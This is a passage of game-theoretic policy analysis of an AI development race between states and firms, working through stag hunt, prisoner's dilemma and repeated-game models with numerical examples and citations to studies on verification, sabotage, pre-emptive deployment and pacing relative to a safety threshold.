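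Smooth adjustment helps because a little restraint moves a state only slightly from what it would choose anyway, so the state gains very little by abandoning it. Suppose halving restraint halves the surplus but cuts the temptation to a quarter. The two states in the round-6 example can then sustain the following path.

| Round | Temptation at full restraint | Restraint sustained | Temptation at that level |
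|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 44% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 30% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 22.8 | 13% | 0.4 |

Restraint shrinks by a third each round after round 1 but never quite reaches zero, so there is no breakdown date to reason back from. This result depends on the assumption that halving restraint more than halves the temptation. If it only halved the temptation, round 6 would fail at every level of restraint, and the agreement would unravel to round 0 again.

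The right assumption depends on what the states agree to. States can gradually loosen a cap on computing power or a fixed testing period, and a state that slightly exceeds a loose cap probably gains little. A ban on AI that launches cyberattacks without human direction is closer to all or nothing. Development speed is also a matter of degree. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed between a full stop and racing. The threat of racing later can support a slower pace now, though in that model the danger of a shared disaster also helps to hold the firms back.

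### Why a stag hunt does not unravel

In a stag hunt the argument fails at its first step, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in a round that both sides know is the last. So it can also be an equilibrium in every earlier round. A known end doesn't rule out mutual racing, though.

Reasoning backward can even favour restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose progress adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits, and suggest that the model may also fit states. Beyond some level of technology, a firm does best to stop if its rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see it and follow, so neither goes further. This result requires each firm to detect a stop immediately. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium.

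A little uncertainty about the rival can keep two calculating states cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. In the same model, firms may suspect that the rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

If two states expect their stag hunt to become a prisoner's dilemma in round 8, restraint unravels from the last round back to round 8, but no further. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium in round 7, whatever they expect to do afterwards, unless a head start gained in round 7 would help in round 8.

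## How rising stakes turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma

That example assumed a switch of games in round 8. The one-round model by Abraham and colleagues shows how growth in the value of AI could cause such a switch. In the model, two countries choose whether to race without seeing each other's choice, and exactly one of them reaches artificial general intelligence first.

### The dividing line

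The first country to succeed receives A and the other receives B. B is smaller than A but more than zero, because the second country can still adopt the technology. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is below one-half. If either races, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as a war between great powers, new weapons in the wrong hands, or an AI that nobody can control.

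Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, and one that races can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from racing:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first part is the extra chance of winning from racing, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. If that is more than c, racing is better than holding back, even when the rival holds back.

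If the rival races, the country loses c whether or not it races too, so racing gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, and a stag hunt, or coordination game, when c is larger.

Let x = 0.3, B = 2 and c = 2. If A is 10, the left side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is less than 2, so the game is a stag hunt. If A rises to 20, the left side is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, which is more than 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at A = 12, where the left side equals 2.

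| Payoff to one country | A = 10, c = 2 | A = 20, c = 2 | A = 20, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| It races alone | 5.6 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| Both race | 4.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| It holds back alone | 2.4 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

In the last column, the shared danger c has grown with the prize A. If c is always 20 per cent of A, it is 4 when A is 20, and the game remains a stag hunt. It would remain one at any larger A, because racing alone would always be worse than mutual restraint by 0.4. If c were 10 per cent of A, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma whenever A was above 4. So for a stag hunt to become a prisoner's dilemma, the prize has to outgrow both the shared danger and B, what the second country gets. If B rose from 2 to 12 while A rose from 10 to 20, the gap between them would still be 8, and a danger of 2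 would still be enough to keep the game a stag hunt.

In the notation of the earlier sections, the cooperation surplus here is c, and the temptation is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If only the prize grows, the temptation rises and the surplus stays the same. However patient the players are, enough growth of this kind makes mutual restraint unstable. Abraham and colleagues assume that c does not depend on A or B, and list this among the model's limitations.

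Rising stakes can weaken restraint even if the game never becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A country that is unsure of its rival should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the rival will hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 80 per cent in the first column of the table and 90 per cent in the last. With A at 200 and c at 40, it is 99 per cent. The game is still a stag hunt, but almost any doubt about the rival would be enough to start a race.

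### Whether the prize is worth winning

The extreme case of a growing prize is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to build it is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They start from the premises of Americans who want their country to race, namely that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

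Katzke and Futerman then argue that, on these premises, winning is itself dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. An AI able to overpower any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a lead that decisive would probably require progress too fast for methods of control to keep up. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

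In the one-round model, this is mostly a claim that c rises with A, since the power that makes the prize valuable also makes it dangerous. The danger of a coup falls mainly on the winner, so it reduces A instead, which also favours a stag hunt. But this holds only if the leaders making the decision count a coup as a loss, and some of them might not, because they expect to be in charge after it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument that a state should race whatever its rival does, because it falls behind if it stops while the rival continues. The paper quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a ban on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage. The institute had pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company that announced investments of more than $53 billion shortly after a public call for such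 a ban.

A state that stops alone does badly in a stag hunt too, so evidence that China is continuing does not show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

A better argument for the prisoner's dilemma is that the prize is worth having for its own sake. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first side to deploy artificial general intelligence wins the whole prize if the system does what its makers intended, and bears the loss from a global catastrophe if it does not. If the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent and the loss is 100, deployment has a positive expected value once the prize exceeds about 18, leaving aside the cost of investment. A large enough prize will outweigh any fixed danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also gets a prisoner's dilemma, but by assuming that states care about their capability relative to their rival's.

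Katzke and Futerman assume that states want only to be secure. Such a state has no reason to build superintelligence if it is certain that its rival won't, so the stag hunt follows almost directly from this assumption. They justify it by noting that advocates of racing present racing as self-defence. Yet they also quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim might race even if its rival had stopped.

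In Roussel and colleagues' model, the AI race can be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which ends in disaster 15 per cent of the time if the racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1. The winner's advantage ranges from 0 to 1, and a safe loss is worth 0.3 when it is 0.7 and nothing when it is 1. If the states are equally capable and fairly sure what building superintelligence would take, the model's formulas make a mutual pause stable when the harm from losing control is at least 0.8 for a winner's advantage of 0.7, and at least 1.6 for an advantage of 1. If the harm is 1.2, raising the winner's advantage from 0.7 to 1 therefore turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

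One state may be ahead of the other. Suppose its lead gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the winner takes all. The leader would match a pause if the harm from losing control exceeded 0.4, but the state behind would do so only if it exceeded 2.8. Between those values, the leader would pause if its rival did, but the rival would race regardless, so the leader could sincerely offer a pause and rightly expect a refusal.

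Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. These are signs of greater concern, but as they acknowledge, the conclusion depends on the other variables staying the same. If governments also came to believe that the winner would gain more, a stable pause would require the perceived harm to be greater still.

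### What moves states between the two games

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used both games to study how a state's attempts to protect itself often make other states less secure. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when mutual cooperation brings larger gains, exploiting the other side brings smaller gains, being exploited does less harm, or mutual defection does more harm. It also becomes more likely when each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate.

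Only the first two of these changes can move states from one game to the other, because the games differ in whether a state does better under mutual restraint or by racing alone. The others affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today, for example, is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. These other changes still matter a great deal, and Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else.

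States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. Jervis gave the example of the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. The corresponding question about AI is how large B is, meaning how well a country could live with coming second.

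Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, implicitly give an optimistic answer. They argue that one country's use of an AI model does not prevent another's, and point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases models anyone can run. An owner can still shut others out, as OpenAI did when it excluded Chinese users. They describe competition over such goods as a stag hunt, in which the stag is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes and partly the gains from commercial development.

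The type of good is evidence about the order of the payoffs but does not determine it. If the country in second place can use much the same technology as the leader, A − B is small and a modest shared danger is enough for a stag hunt. This is more convincing for medical research or office software than for weapons, where an advantage for one side is a disadvantage for the other. Babic and Wong illustrate the "race" they reject with two drivers speeding towards a cliff in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where each wants the other to swerve first. Game theorists call that game Chicken, and rejecting it does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma.

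Jervis warned that a prisoner's dilemma can turn into Chicken if the cost of a breakdown becomes high enough to make mutual defection each side's worst outcome. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic in their model, but there the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. Suppose A is 20, and c is 2 if one country races and 6 if both do. Racing alone is still worth 12.6 and mutual restraint 11, but mutual racing now brings 5, less than the 5.4 from holding back alone. Each country would then want to convince the other that it was determined to race, so that the other would give way. A campaign to persuade governments that a two-sided race would be disastrous could have this effect if they still thought a one-sided race was fairly safe.

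### Reassurance or enforcement

In a stag hunt, a state needs reason to believe that its rival is holding back. Jervis noted that inspections help when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, and Katzke and Futerman argue that the inspections need not be perfect. Their example of the trust dilemma has payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. They add that political leaders' awareness of the danger may be enough to enforce a treaty.

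The conclusion depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that building superintelligence would end in loss of control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

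Suppose a state is initially 60 per cent sure that its rival is holding back, and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. When A is 10 and c is 2, the one-round model requires the state to be 80 per cent sure. A clean report can make it that sure only if inspectors catch at least 62.5 per cent of breaches. The required detection rate rises to 83 per cent when A is 20 and c is 4, and to 98.5 per cent when A is 200 and c is 40. Verification that was good enough for one generation of AI may therefore be inadequate for the next, even though the game is still a stag hunt.

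Even perfect verification is not enough to secure restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. With A at 20 and c at 2, a country that knows its rival is holding back still gains 1.6 by racing. A penalty above 1.6 would remove that gain if punishment were certain, and a penalty above 3.2 would do so if the chance of punishment were one-half. Inspections are still necessary, because nobody can punish a breach without knowing about it.

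In a repeated game, the loss of future cooperation can serve as the penalty for defecting, though in Abraham and colleagues' repeated version of the model this threat is weaker the sooner artificial general intelligence is likely to arrive. Penalties written into a treaty would also have to be very large. Katzke and Futerman write that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. This is a minor difficulty if the game is a trust dilemma, as they argue, but a serious one if it isn't, because enforcement works by changing the payoffs.

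### Mistaking one game for the other

A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will rely on inspections and goodwill, and its rival will race. With A at 20 and c at 2, it gets 5.4 instead of the 9 it would have had in an open race. A government that makes the opposite mistake will race when it could have had mutual restraint. With A at 20 and c at 4, both countries then get 7 instead of 11.

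Jervis described both errors. He thought that British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances and tried to satisfy him, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. He illustrated the opposite error by quoting Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1949 that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection would prove Soviet hostility, and a frightened Soviet Union would look the same as an aggressive one.

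Analysts sometimes leave out the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway, only Russia did, or both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not mention the possibility that neither would. An analysis of AI that compares only an American victory, a Chinese victory and a close race also omits mutual restraint, and will recommend racing whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

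Racing is the best reply to racing in both games, so a rival's past behaviour during a race reveals little about its preferences. A Chinese government that would gladly have stopped if America had would still have spent the past few years building data centres, as would one that would have raced regardless. A government that wrongly assumes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and therefore races will see its rival race too, and may take this as proof that it was right.

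The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If A is 20 and one thinks that c is 4 while the other thinks it is 2, the first sees a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The second will race, and if the first knows this, it will race too. In a single round, the less worried government decides the outcome. Persuading it that the danger is real could do more for restraint than further assurances of good intentions. As the prize grows, it must be convinced of a greater danger, since c must exceed 1.6 when A is 10 and 3.6 when A is 20.

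Jervis suggested breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it has not. A short, verified pause by both countries would be one such transaction, and would be better evidence of a rival's preferences than years of open competition. But it would be evidence only of the rival's preferences at the current stakes. A government that sincerely prefers mutual restraint when A is 10 may prefer to race alone when A is 20.

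## When one side could win a lasting advantage

A larger prize gives a state more reason to break the agreement, but its rival can still respond by racing. That response no longer works if the state gains a lasting advantage, meaning a lead so large that the loser can neither punish the winner nor catch up. The cooperation a cheater would forfeit may still be very valuable, but the threat to withdraw it no longer deters a state that expects its rival to be unable to punish it.

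### Losing the power to punish

Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, with δ = 0.9, but a breach now has a chance q of giving the breacher a permanent lead, so that it receives 5 in every round. If the attempt fails, the rival races too and both get 1 from then on. Holding back for ever is worth 30. A breach is worth 5 now plus 9 × (5q + 1 − q) later, or 14 + 36q in total. Restraint therefore holds only if q is at most about 44 per cent.

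Greater patience hardly raises the limit on q, because a patient state also puts more weight on the lead it would keep. The limit is 49 per cent at δ = 0.99 and never exceeds 50 per cent.

A game can also end for reasons unrelated to a breach, and the effective discount factor already accounts for that by multiplying δ by the probability of another round. A race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) combines the two problems, because any round may be the last and a state that has breached is more likely to be ahead when the last round comes.

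### A race that can end in any round

Abraham and colleagues built a repeated version of their one-round model to capture this. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the two countries receive interim payoffs from ordinary AI progress and play again. Each gets C if both held back and D if both raced, while a country that raced alone gets F. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-round model, and the game ends. The model has no separate discount factor, so p alone determines how much future rounds count.

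Suppose first that each country has to pick one strategy and keep to it until AGI arrives. Restraint is then stable only if

((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) × (1 − p)/p < C − F.

Let (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 3.6 and c = 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, and let C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 1.5. The left side of the condition for restraint is positive and the right side is −0.5, so restraint fails at every value of p.

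If the countries can respond to each other and both follow the grim trigger, restraint holds when

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the loss from setting off a race. The race makes it certain that AGI will arrive with the shared danger c, and it lowers interim payoffs while the countries wait for AGI, which takes p/(1 − p) rounds on average. The right side is the gain from moving first, which is one round of higher interim payoffs and a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in the round of the breach.

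| p | Cost of setting off a race | Advantage of moving first | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 1.3 | Holds easily |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | Barely holds |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | Fails |

With these numbers, restraint fails once p drops below about 0.45. A low p leaves fewer rounds in which to punish a breach and makes it more likely that the head start will decide the race. As p approaches 0, the condition becomes c > (0.5 − x)(A − B), which separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma in the one-round game. So an imminent arrival destroys restraint in a prisoner's dilemma but not necessarily in a stag hunt.

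Slow detection lowers p, because a round lasts until the rival notices a breach and AGI has longer to arrive in the meantime.

Abraham and colleagues assume that p is the same whether or not the countries race. Racing then affects who wins but not when, which is hard to believe because an "accelerated" strategy should bring the win sooner. Suppose p is 0.5 under mutual restraint and 0.2 once anyone races. With A = 20 and B = 2, holding back is worth 12 and breaching is worth 12.2. An agreement that barely held with a constant p now fails, because the breach itself makes it less likely that the rival will have time to respond.

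They also keep p fixed from round to round, noting that accumulated research could make AGI more likely each round but leaving a changing p to future work. Suppose p starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 a round. In round 0, a government would lose 3.3 instead of 6.5 by setting off a race, because fewer rounds are likely to follow. Restraint still passes the test in that round and first fails it in round 5, when p is 0.4. If both governments can foresee this, restraint can unravel back to round 0, by the same argument as for a known breakdown date.

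A falling p therefore weakens restraint even if the prize, the danger and the interim payoffs never change. So news can damage an agreement that both sides are keeping. A scientific result that brought AGI closer would make each government less willing to hold back, and a disappointing one would make it more willing. If two governments interpret the same result differently, the one that believes AGI is nearer will want to breach first, and its rival has to take that into account.

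### Sabotage and wonder weapons

States can also harm each other's projects directly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the United States and China in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that might follow from AGI breakthroughs, followed by repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

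Repetition can increase the gain from a breach when one side could win a permanent lead. The folk theorem shows that repetition can make cooperation possible, but its punishments require a rival that is still able to inflict them. In the example with a permanent lead, a breach gains a state 2 if the game is played once. If the game is repeated, with δ = 0.9 and a 60 per cent chance of a permanent lead, a breach is worth 35.6 against 30 for holding back, a gain of 5.6. The gain is larger because the winner has more rounds in which to enjoy the lead. Sabotage could work in the same way, because a state whose data centres are wrecked this year has less to race with next year.

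Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Cooperation would then mean nonproliferation, with both states trying to keep dangerous systems from spreading.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* covers a later point, when the race is under way and each state must decide whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. The paper uses real options theory, which treats an irreversible investment like a financial option. An investor who waits may learn something that prevents an expensive mistake, so waiting is usually worth more when the venture is more uncertain.

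In the model, the economic value of AGI, V, grows unpredictably. A deployed system works as its makers intended with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first state to deploy pays an investment cost I. If the system works, that state receives V and the other receives nothing. If the system fails, both lose H.

Unlike an investor who stays out of a risky venture, a state that waits does not escape the loss if deployment fails, because a catastrophe caused by its rival is just as bad for it as one it causes itself. H therefore cancels out when a state compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Going first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large H is, but its expected value is positive only when V is above (I + (1 − π)H)/π. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", since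 a state in it will deploy even though the expected value is negative.

For example, if π = 0.85, H = 100 and I = 5, the region runs from V = 5.9 to V = 23.5. At V = 20, a state expects −3 if it deploys first and −15 if it lets its rival deploy first, so it deploys. If H rises to 200, the region runs from 5.9 to 41.2. The greater danger does not make states deploy any earlier, because the lower limit stays the same, but it gives more of the deployments they would choose anyway a negative expected payoff.

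The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. If each side can retaliate, a state that declines to strike first can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The paper predicts that in the AI race, even a limited disaster that might frighten both governments would not slow them unless it also led them to change the payoffs.

Fear of catastrophe can even make states deploy sooner. If a state thinks its own system has an 85 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 80 per cent, deploying first also lowers the chance of catastrophe. With H at 50, this state would deploy once V reached 2.9. With H at 100, it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first.

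This logic depends on each state expecting its rival to deploy if it waits, as the paper acknowledges. The paper distinguishes its case from that of Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice to race or hold back before the race begins. If each state trusted the other to wait, then at V = 20 each would compare −3 for deploying with 0 for waiting, and both would wait. So inside the suicide region the two states face something like a stag hunt, in which racing is only one of the equilibria.

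That is reassuring only if V stops growing before it reaches 23.5. Above that level, a state gains by deploying even if its rival would have waited forever. If both expect V to reach 23.5, then just below it each would rather deploy at a small loss than risk losing 15 a moment later. The same reasoning applies at every lower value down to 5.9. Mutual waiting could survive if AI progress levelled off at V = 20, but if both states expect further growth, it could end long before V reaches 20.

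### Why inspections help early and not late

Inspections can delay this collapse. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years from being able to deploy, a state has no reason to hurry and can continue its safety research. Under the paper's formula, if five years of research give π = 0.85, three more raise it to about 0.95. At V = 20, those three years turn an expected loss of 3 into an expected gain of 9.

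Near the end, a lagging state learns from the same monitoring that it is about to lose. Suppose the leader is about to deploy a system with a 95 per cent chance of working, and the lagging state could immediately deploy one with an 85 per cent chance. The lagging state's expected payoff is −5 if it waits and −3 if it deploys first. It therefore deploys, raising the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 15 per cent. *Strategic Preemption* calls this a "breakout" and recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. In this example, the lagging state would wait if whoever came second were guaranteed about 6 per cent of the value.

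The example may overstate the danger because it assumes the lagging state is only slightly behind. A state with nothing to deploy cannot break out in this way. It could still try sabotage, and an inspection regime that revealed the locations of the leader's data centres would make that easier.

### How long a lead would last

All of these results assume that whoever wins stays ahead. If the rival eventually catches up, restraint can still be better than a breach. Suppose a breach is certain to succeed, so that the breacher gets 5 in every round until its rival catches up, and both then race and get 1 in every round. At δ = 0.9, restraint is better if the lead lasts six rounds or fewer. If a round is a year, governments this patient would still prefer restraint if a breach gave them a five-year lead, but not if it gave them a ten-year lead.

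The argument that a lead would last rests mainly on two claims about the technology. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that AGI will replace human thinking at almost no cost per additional task and will design better versions of itself. A small lead would then grow and extend to military power, so the paper sets the second state's share close to zero. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also warn that AI could rupture the balance of power. They describe a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals use preventive sabotage against any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance.

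In repeated-game terms, Hendrycks and his co-writers move the punishment to before the breakthrough, when the rival can still inflict it. The rival must then notice the bid for a lasting advantage in time and be willing to risk a war over it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. But a lasting advantage makes restraint hard to enforce, so his approach depends heavily on resilience, meaning the trailing state's ability to withstand what the leader can do.

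Others doubt that the winner would keep its lead. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a second-mover advantage. They think a country in second place could plausibly benefit from the leader's work, and they cite evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models while China may concentrate on deploying them widely. If most of the gains come from use, inventing AGI first matters less. The suicide region shrinks as the second state's share of the value grows. When that share is a quarter, the lower limit in the example above doubles from 5.9 to 11.8, and at about 43 per cent the region disappears.

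Much of the disagreement is about which kind of advantage would last. A separate RAND study examines when early leads in AGI become durable economic dominance and when they bring only temporary gains. Whether a military advantage would last depends largely on whether nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes papers on how the race relates to the nuclear revolution, the change that nuclear weapons brought to relations between great powers. If both sides kept the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, the loser of an AI race could still deter an invasion. But it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a forbidden training run, and if it had fallen too far behind to race, it would have no smaller AI-related punishment to threaten instead. The agreement might therefore break down even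 if nuclear deterrence survived.

Resilience might protect both sides. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to strengthen its AI ecosystem and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise puts resilience and risk management at the centre of a competitive strategy. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to slow progress towards AGI, but it could make a slowdown easier to agree on. In the example with δ = 0.9, China would no longer gain by breaching if American preparations cut its chance of winning a permanent lead that way from 60 to 30 per cent. Chinese preparations would likewise reduce the United States' gain from a breach, so each side would have an interest in the other being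 hard to defeat.

Governments may act on their beliefs about a lead before anyone learns whether it would last. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants weren't making real decisions, but the exercises suggest how an agreement could fail. A government that wrongly put its chance of a permanent lead at 60 per cent would breach the agreement, and a rival that knew this would have reason to breach it first.

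## When the shared danger grows along with the prize

In the suicide region, each side loses a fixed amount in a catastrophe, and raising that amount does not make either side wait. Abraham and colleagues' one-round model is more hopeful if the shared danger grows in proportion to the prize, because a game that starts as a stag hunt then remains one. A disaster that wiped out the whole AI economy would meet this condition, since the loss would be whatever AI was worth by then.

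Fudenberg and Koh analyse such a disaster in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026. That month, Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. The question also applies to two rival states, which have no government above them.

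### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any moment. A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time. Its profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The examples below use the paper's values, α = 2 and β = 1. With these values, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4, and one more unit for its rival cuts that profit by 63 per cent. If both gain a unit, both earn about 2.7 times as much.

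The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, also rises, but at a fixed speed g that is slower than the firms advance when they race. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which never falls as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A constant hazard of 0.9 leaves a 41 per cent chance of getting through one unit of time without a disaster. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

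Restraint in this model means pacing, in which both firms develop at speed g and stay exactly on the threshold. Suppose g is 0.5 and the discount rate r is 3. Under pacing, profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.5, so a firm's future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 times its current rate of profit. If both firms race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard adds to the discount rate. At a hazard of 0.9, future profits are worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 times the current rate.

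Multiplying all profits by ten would not change either figure, because a disaster would destroy the larger prize as well. The prize's rate of growth does affect the comparison. If α were 3 and the hazard stayed the same, racing would be worth 0.526 and pacing 0.500, so both firms would prefer an open race.

The danger would probably increase as AI moved further beyond what safety research could handle. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this changing danger with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same amount. In their example, the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises to about 3.2 after one unit of racing. That race is worth 0.345, so its effective hazard is 0.9. Early danger affects the effective hazard more than later danger does, because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

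### From deadlock to stag hunt

The growth rate of profits is higher by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 here, when both firms race than when both pace. If the effective hazard is below this lower cutoff, the extra growth is worth the risk. Permanent pacing is then impossible, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the value of an open race, whatever its rival does.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 1 here, which is the growth in its own profit that a firm gives up if it alone slows from full speed to g. Between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not, because a firm that was slightly ahead would do better to stay on the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slowed down.

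These ranges correspond to games from earlier sections. If the hazard is constant and each firm must choose one speed forever, the model's formulas give these payoffs.

| Payoff to one firm | Hazard 0.4 | Hazard 0.9 | Hazard 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| It races alone | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.385 |
| Both race | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| It paces alone | 0.294 | 0.256 | 0.244 |
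| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

More danger moves the game from deadlock towards a stag hunt, and faster growth in profits moves it back. In the middle column, both firms would race if they could not react to each other, so pacing is possible only because each firm can see what the other does and respond.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium of this simplified game in all three columns. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so a firm that slows down while a level rival races does not reduce it. A firm that is ahead controls the danger, but its gain from slowing depends on how its rival behaves after catching up. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh, one firm is on the threshold, its rival is 0.1 behind, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader paces until the rival draws level and both then race, the leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448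 from racing at once. If the rival instead joins it in pacing after catching up, the leader gets 0.370.

### What makes pacing easier

A higher hazard raises the effective hazard and leaves both cutoffs where they are, so it favours pacing.

Patience matters less than in the repeated games of earlier sections. The cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate, so if the hazard is constant, a patient firm is no more willing to pace than an impatient one. Each firm sees a change of speed immediately, so an impatient firm cannot gain quickly from a breach. Patience helps only if the danger rises with distance from the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. With the rising hazard in the paper's example, a discount rate of 2 gives an effective hazard of about 1.12, above the upper cutoff. A rate of 3 gives 0.9, and a rate of 10 gives about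 0.33, below the lower cutoff.

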